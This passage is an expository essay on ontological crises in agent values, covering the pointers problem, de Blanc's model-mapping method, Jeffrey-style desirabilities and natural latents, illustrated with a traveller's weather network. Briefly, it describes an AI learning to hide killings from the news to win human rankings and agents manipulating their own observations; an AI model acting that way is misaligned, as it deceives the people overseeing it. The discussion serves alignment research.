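The plain network in this comparison had to learn from the record how the boxes were related, without assuming that the player wanted points. It did fairly well in the first experiment, but it learned nothing from a single round and missed the sharp change in people's ratings after the first match with Box 1. In the second experiment it could infer nothing, because actions provide no evidence about a utility function unless we assume the two are connected.

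There were few participants, and the game was simple enough for them to expect nearly perfect play. Even so, when one late round suggested that the player could see neither box, their average rating stayed short of certainty, while the best-choice model became certain. Several participants explained that the player might have made a mistake.

The best-choice model makes the same predictions in both experiments, and participants' ratings were also similar. A player who cannot see Box 1 chooses in the same way as one who sees it but gets no points for differing from it. Participants could tell ignorance from indifference only because they knew from the rules which kind of card was in use.

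## What becomes of the utility function when the network's variables change?

If an agent drops a variable from its network, any part of its utility function that depends on that variable loses its meaning, even if the agent's predictions stay the same. The exchanges in earlier sections avoided this problem because they kept the variables fixed and changed only the tables, the arrows or the utilities.

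### A network without the front

Suppose the traveller adopts a network with only two variables, rain and ferry, and an arrow from rain to ferry. Rain has probability 0.41, and the company cancels the ferry with probability 0.363 if it rains and 0.120 if it does not. These three numbers give every combination of rain and cancellation the same probability as her old network did. Her utilities depend only on the rain and the ferry, so she still walks.

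Now suppose she also dislikes being on the coast path during a front, even a dry one, so a front lowers her utility of walking by 3. In the old network, this reduces the expected utility of walking by 0.9, to 5.82, and she takes the ferry. The new network has no front, so she cannot tell when to subtract the 3. The exchange that made rain more likely on days without a front would cause the same problem, because it made her utility for a dry walk depend on the front.

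She could prepare for the change while she still has the old tables. For each combination of rain and ferry, she works out the probability of a front and subtracts 3 times that probability from the utility of walking.

| Rain | Ferry | Probability | Probability of a front | New utility of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | cancelled | 0.149 | 0.91 | −0.72 |
| yes | runs | 0.261 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
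| no | cancelled | 0.071 | 0.21 | 9.37 |
| no | runs | 0.519 | 0.03 | 9.91 |

The average is again 5.82, so she takes the ferry. Her utility for a walk now depends on whether the ferry runs, even though she would not be on it, because a cancellation is a sign of a front.

These utilities are correct only while the rain and the ferry are her only evidence about the front. If the coastguard tells her that a front is coming, walking is worth −0.2 by her original utilities. By the new ones it is worth 0.84, even if she correctly updates her probabilities for rain and cancellation. She would then wrongly prefer walking to an alternative worth 0.5.

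A different hidden variable can also replace the front. A friend of hers explains the same records by low pressure at sea, which he thinks occurs half the time. In his network, rain has probability 0.704 with low pressure and 0.116 without it, and cancellation has probability 0.42 with low pressure and 0.02 without it. His network gives rain and cancellation the same joint distribution as hers. If she asks him to choose for her and mentions that she dislikes fronts, he has to decide whether low pressure counts as a front, and he can't determine that from records of rain and ferries.

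### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values mostly depend on latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about facts they will never learn. For example, they want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, not just to believe that the person is.

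Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a causal network and a utility function over the variables in it. The agent may never find out how much utility it received. For example, we could pay someone to engrave our names on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would mind if they left the names off, even though we might never find out.

The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. To the agent, its latent variables seem to point to real things, and some of them do. For example, even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. But a person can value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value.

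Wentworth is mainly concerned with AI systems that try to act on a person's values. Suppose such a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news low but does not notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the system may learn to keep killings out of the news. Asking the person to rank the system's actions instead does not solve the problem, because people cannot foresee all the effects of an action and may lack the concepts to describe it, as people before modern science did for genetic engineering. The system's predictions may be poor if it relies on the person's model, but its own model may lack the inputs to the person's utility function.

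The person's choices cannot supply the missing information, because they depend only on the person's estimates of the latent variables. We also cannot learn from them how the person values variables that they cannot affect. If the traveller disliked fronts equally wherever she was, every option would lose 0.9, and nobody could detect the dislike from her choices.

Latent variables are still useful to an agent. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) describes how Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell think about such agents. In their view, a realistic agent cannot list every possible world, so it stores its network as small reusable pieces, like the functions in a computer program. It also uses latent variables to explain correlations. For example, early twentieth-century biologists found that some species shared long lists of traits, and inferred an unobserved common ancestor.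 Someone who explains that things with bark also have roots "because they're trees" is using a latent variable in the same way.

The network's observation variables are connected to the agent's senses and its action variables to the agent's limbs or motors, but its latent variables have no fixed connection to the world. Two agents can make the same predictions about a loaded die even if one explains the rolls by an unknown bias and the other treats them as correlated in a complicated way. Wentworth thinks that most minds settle on similar latent variables in practice. A reader objected that people who share a language and a culture are a biased sample, and that the languages of remote peoples contain many words with no simple translation.

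An agent of this kind does not have to calculate its total utility before it acts. To choose between two lunches, it needs only the difference in their expected utilities. If utility is a sum of terms, the terms that the choice doesn't affect cancel out. This saves a lot of computation, but it also means that an agent could adopt a network that lacks a variable it cares about and not notice until a decision affected that variable.

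### Mapping a new model onto an old one

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a single agent that replaces its own model. He called the result an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things a model refers to. In his example, an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

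One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility on the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's designers care about its effects on the world, and observations only indicate those effects. An agent that values the observations themselves may try to manipulate them.

His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A contains the probabilities of the observations in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

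De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state).

To find φ, he also needs a map ψ in the other direction. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into old states, apply the old model's prediction for an action and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. This gives four conditions, of which the first two must hold for every action:

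- T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ
- T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ
- A₁ ≈ A₀ φ
- A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the maps that minimise their sum. (The formula printed in the paper has one map too many in the terms for observations, but the text describes the conditions correctly.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The following map is the best result from ten runs of a simple search, each started from a random point. The agent's goal in the paper is to stand at the right end, and the last column adds a second goal for comparison.

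| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as one would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it has arrived. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

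We can also apply de Blanc's method to the traveller. Suppose each day's weather is a fresh draw from her old distribution, whatever she does, and she observes only the rain and the ferry. The best map from her smaller network then assigns a front the probabilities in the first table of this section, and all four conditions hold exactly. So the method gives the same utilities as averaging over the front.

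With the friend's network, it does not give a single answer. On a wet day when the ferry runs, for instance, the map must give fronts a total probability of 0.52, but it can divide this between days with and without low pressure in many ways. Every such division satisfies the conditions exactly, but different divisions lead to different utilities for walking when there is low pressure.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It does not cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. The search also always returns some map, even if an old state has no counterpart in the new model, so an agent that valued ghosts would end up valuing whatever in the new model most resembled them.

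### Utility without complete worlds

These difficulties arise because utility is a function of complete states. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) proposes defining utility on propositions instead. He argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and utility is a function of worlds that a program could compute to any desired precision. On this view, an agent that cares about beauty in a universe made of quarks needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

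Demski uses Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent can assign a desirability to any proposition it can think about. Chairs and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience. The theory doesn't require complete worlds, since it may always be possible to add detail to a proposition. The desirabilities only have to be coherent, which means that the desirability of E must be the weighted average of the desirabilities of "E and A" and "E and not A" (Jeffrey's averaging rule).

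Suppose the traveller has never heard of fronts and gives walking in the rain a desirability of 2. She then learns that fronts exist and that 66% of rainy days have one. A rainy walk could now be worth 2 with a front and 2 without, or 1 with a front and 3.93 without. Both pairs average to 2 when weighted by the probability of a front, so both are coherent.

Her old desirabilities therefore remain meaningful when she adds a variable. She keeps them as averages of the desirabilities of more detailed propositions. If she drops a variable, she forgets the detailed propositions and keeps the averages. But coherence doesn't determine the desirabilities being averaged, so it doesn't determine whether she should care about fronts.

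Evidence works as it does in Jeffrey's theory, so after learning E the agent values A at the desirability of "A and E". Demski stresses that the agent only has to update such expectations, and never has to evaluate a whole world. He illustrates this with an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of an endless future, because a program that searched for the first press would run forever if the button was never pressed.

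The expectation can still be easy to compute. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it will never press the button and a 0.45 chance that it will first press it on day 1, with the chance halving each day after that. The desirability of its situation starts at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. It falls to 6.4 after one day without a press, to 0.6 after three days and to −9.8 after ten. Pressing the button is worth 10 at any time, so the agent presses it at once.

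Demski would go further and drop the utility function. He prefers a framework based on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to statements the agent has not had time to prove or disprove. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. He admits that if delay brought some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would stop delaying.

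Vanessa Kosoy, in a published review of the post, agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks Demski only hints at a solution. She says a complete one would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also doubts that the button example generalises. Suppose a program chosen at random starts at the beginning of time, and someone presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can compute the probability of what happens over any finite sequence of days, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that requires knowing which programs eventually stop. Demski later acknowledged that, for the sake of illustration, he had combined separate points about propositions and computability into a false dichotomy.

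Kosoy's alternative, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with ones based on sets of probability distributions. Kosoy concedes that it has its own drawback, a condition called the monotonicity principle.

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy also gives a more direct construction. The agent starts with a rough model that contains everything its utility function refers to and leaves many probabilities open. Each more detailed hypothesis must come with an interpretation map ι from its states to the rough model's states, and must respect the rough model's rules for how states change. If r is the utility function on the rough model, the utility of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

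This resembles de Blanc's formula, but each hypothesis contains its map from the start, so the agent never has to search for one after changing its model. If the traveller's rough model included fronts, her friend's network could be one of her hypotheses only if it specified which of its states were fronts. However, the rough model can never change. If it allows the number of ghosts to be zero, it can still describe a world without them, but no later discovery can make the agent value something that its rough model cannot express. Kosoy leaves open how well such an agent can learn if two hypotheses predict the same observations but interpret them differently.

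### Natural latents

An agent might instead look for latent variables that any other good model would also contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent, Alice, can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of the one used by another agent, Bob. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, each of which may be a large collection of measurements. They may disagree about everything else. A *natural latent* is a variable Λ that satisfies two conditions:

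- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post, gives an example in which one person draws random green and purple lines. A second person copies only the green lines and adds their own purple ones. The pattern of green lines is a natural latent over the two pictures, because either picture shows it and the pictures have nothing else in common.

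Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is enough for Bob's variable to determine Alice's. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so the values of Alice's variable that we calculate from each must be too. But these values are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's variable is therefore constant for each value of Bob's variable, which means Bob's variable determines it.

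For the converse, suppose Alice's variable is a function of whichever latent variable Bob uses. Bob can use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

The traveller's smaller network is an example of this case. With rain as X₁ and the ferry as X₂, the front satisfies mediation, but in her new network the rain itself explains the connection. The front is not a function of the rain. Her uncertainty about the front is 0.88 bits, where a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. It is still 0.55 bits if she sees only the rain, and 0.75 bits if she sees only the ferry. Her dislike of the front was lost when the network changed because the front is far from natural over these two variables.

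More evidence can make the front natural, at least approximately. Suppose the records cover twenty towns on the north coast and twenty on the south. Each town has rain with probability 0.9 during a front and 0.2 otherwise, independently of the others. If we infer a front whenever at least twelve towns on a given coast are wet, we are wrong on fewer than one day in 10,000. Either coast is therefore enough to infer the front, and the front explains all the correlation between the coasts. Any other variables that explain this correlation must almost determine the front. The friend's low pressure, which occurs half the time, could no longer explain it.

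The theorem also covers cases where its conditions hold only approximately, as is usual in practice. With two observables, if the error in mediation is at most ε₁ bits and the error in redundancy at most ε₂, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so by the theorem the bias determines this result to within about 0.12 bits. For the front, with only the rain and the ferry, the bound is 1.5 bits, which is uninformative because there are only 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the front to begin with.

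Other examples include the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate from any sufficiently large part of it, and the bias of a loaded die. The bias satisfies the conditions much better if we treat the first 500 rolls and the next 500 as two observables than if we treat all 1,000 rolls as separate observables, because the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

If a utility function u depends only on natural latents, we can carry it over to a new model. The theorem guarantees a function g that recovers the old latent variable from the new one, Λ′, so the new utility function is u(g(Λ′)). With forty towns, the traveller could keep her dislike of fronts and almost never misjudge whether there is one. In the approximate case, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the old variable but not the loss of utility from errors. An error on one day in 10,000 hardly matters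 if a front lowers utility by 3, but it would matter if a front lowered it by 100,000.

The theorem does not show how to find g. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables. The agents must also agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide the observables into parts, and natural latents do not exist for every division. Many of the values behind the pointers problem fail the redundancy condition. For example, nothing we will ever observe determines whether a missing person is happy.

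Part of the mathematics was also unsettled until recently. Wentworth and Lorell had used a weaker, *stochastic* definition in earlier work, under which Λ may contain some randomness. X₁ and X₂ need not determine Λ, but once we know either of them, learning the other gives us no more information about Λ. A reader illustrated this with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If the two change at about the same temperature, we learn as much about the temperature from either one as from both, but we can't determine it exactly. Whether the temperature is below that point is then a natural latent in the stricter sense.

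Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate one in the stricter sense. They offered a $500 prize for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was invalid, and they could not repair it. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes further attempts at a proof by Harwood and Jeremy Gillen. Wentworth and Lorell have since added a note to their post announcing a new proof, which appeared in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on this result, because it uses the stricter definition throughout.

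There are still few detailed applications. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a newcomer to this research, criticizes the literature for having too few worked examples and connecting them only loosely to the mathematics.
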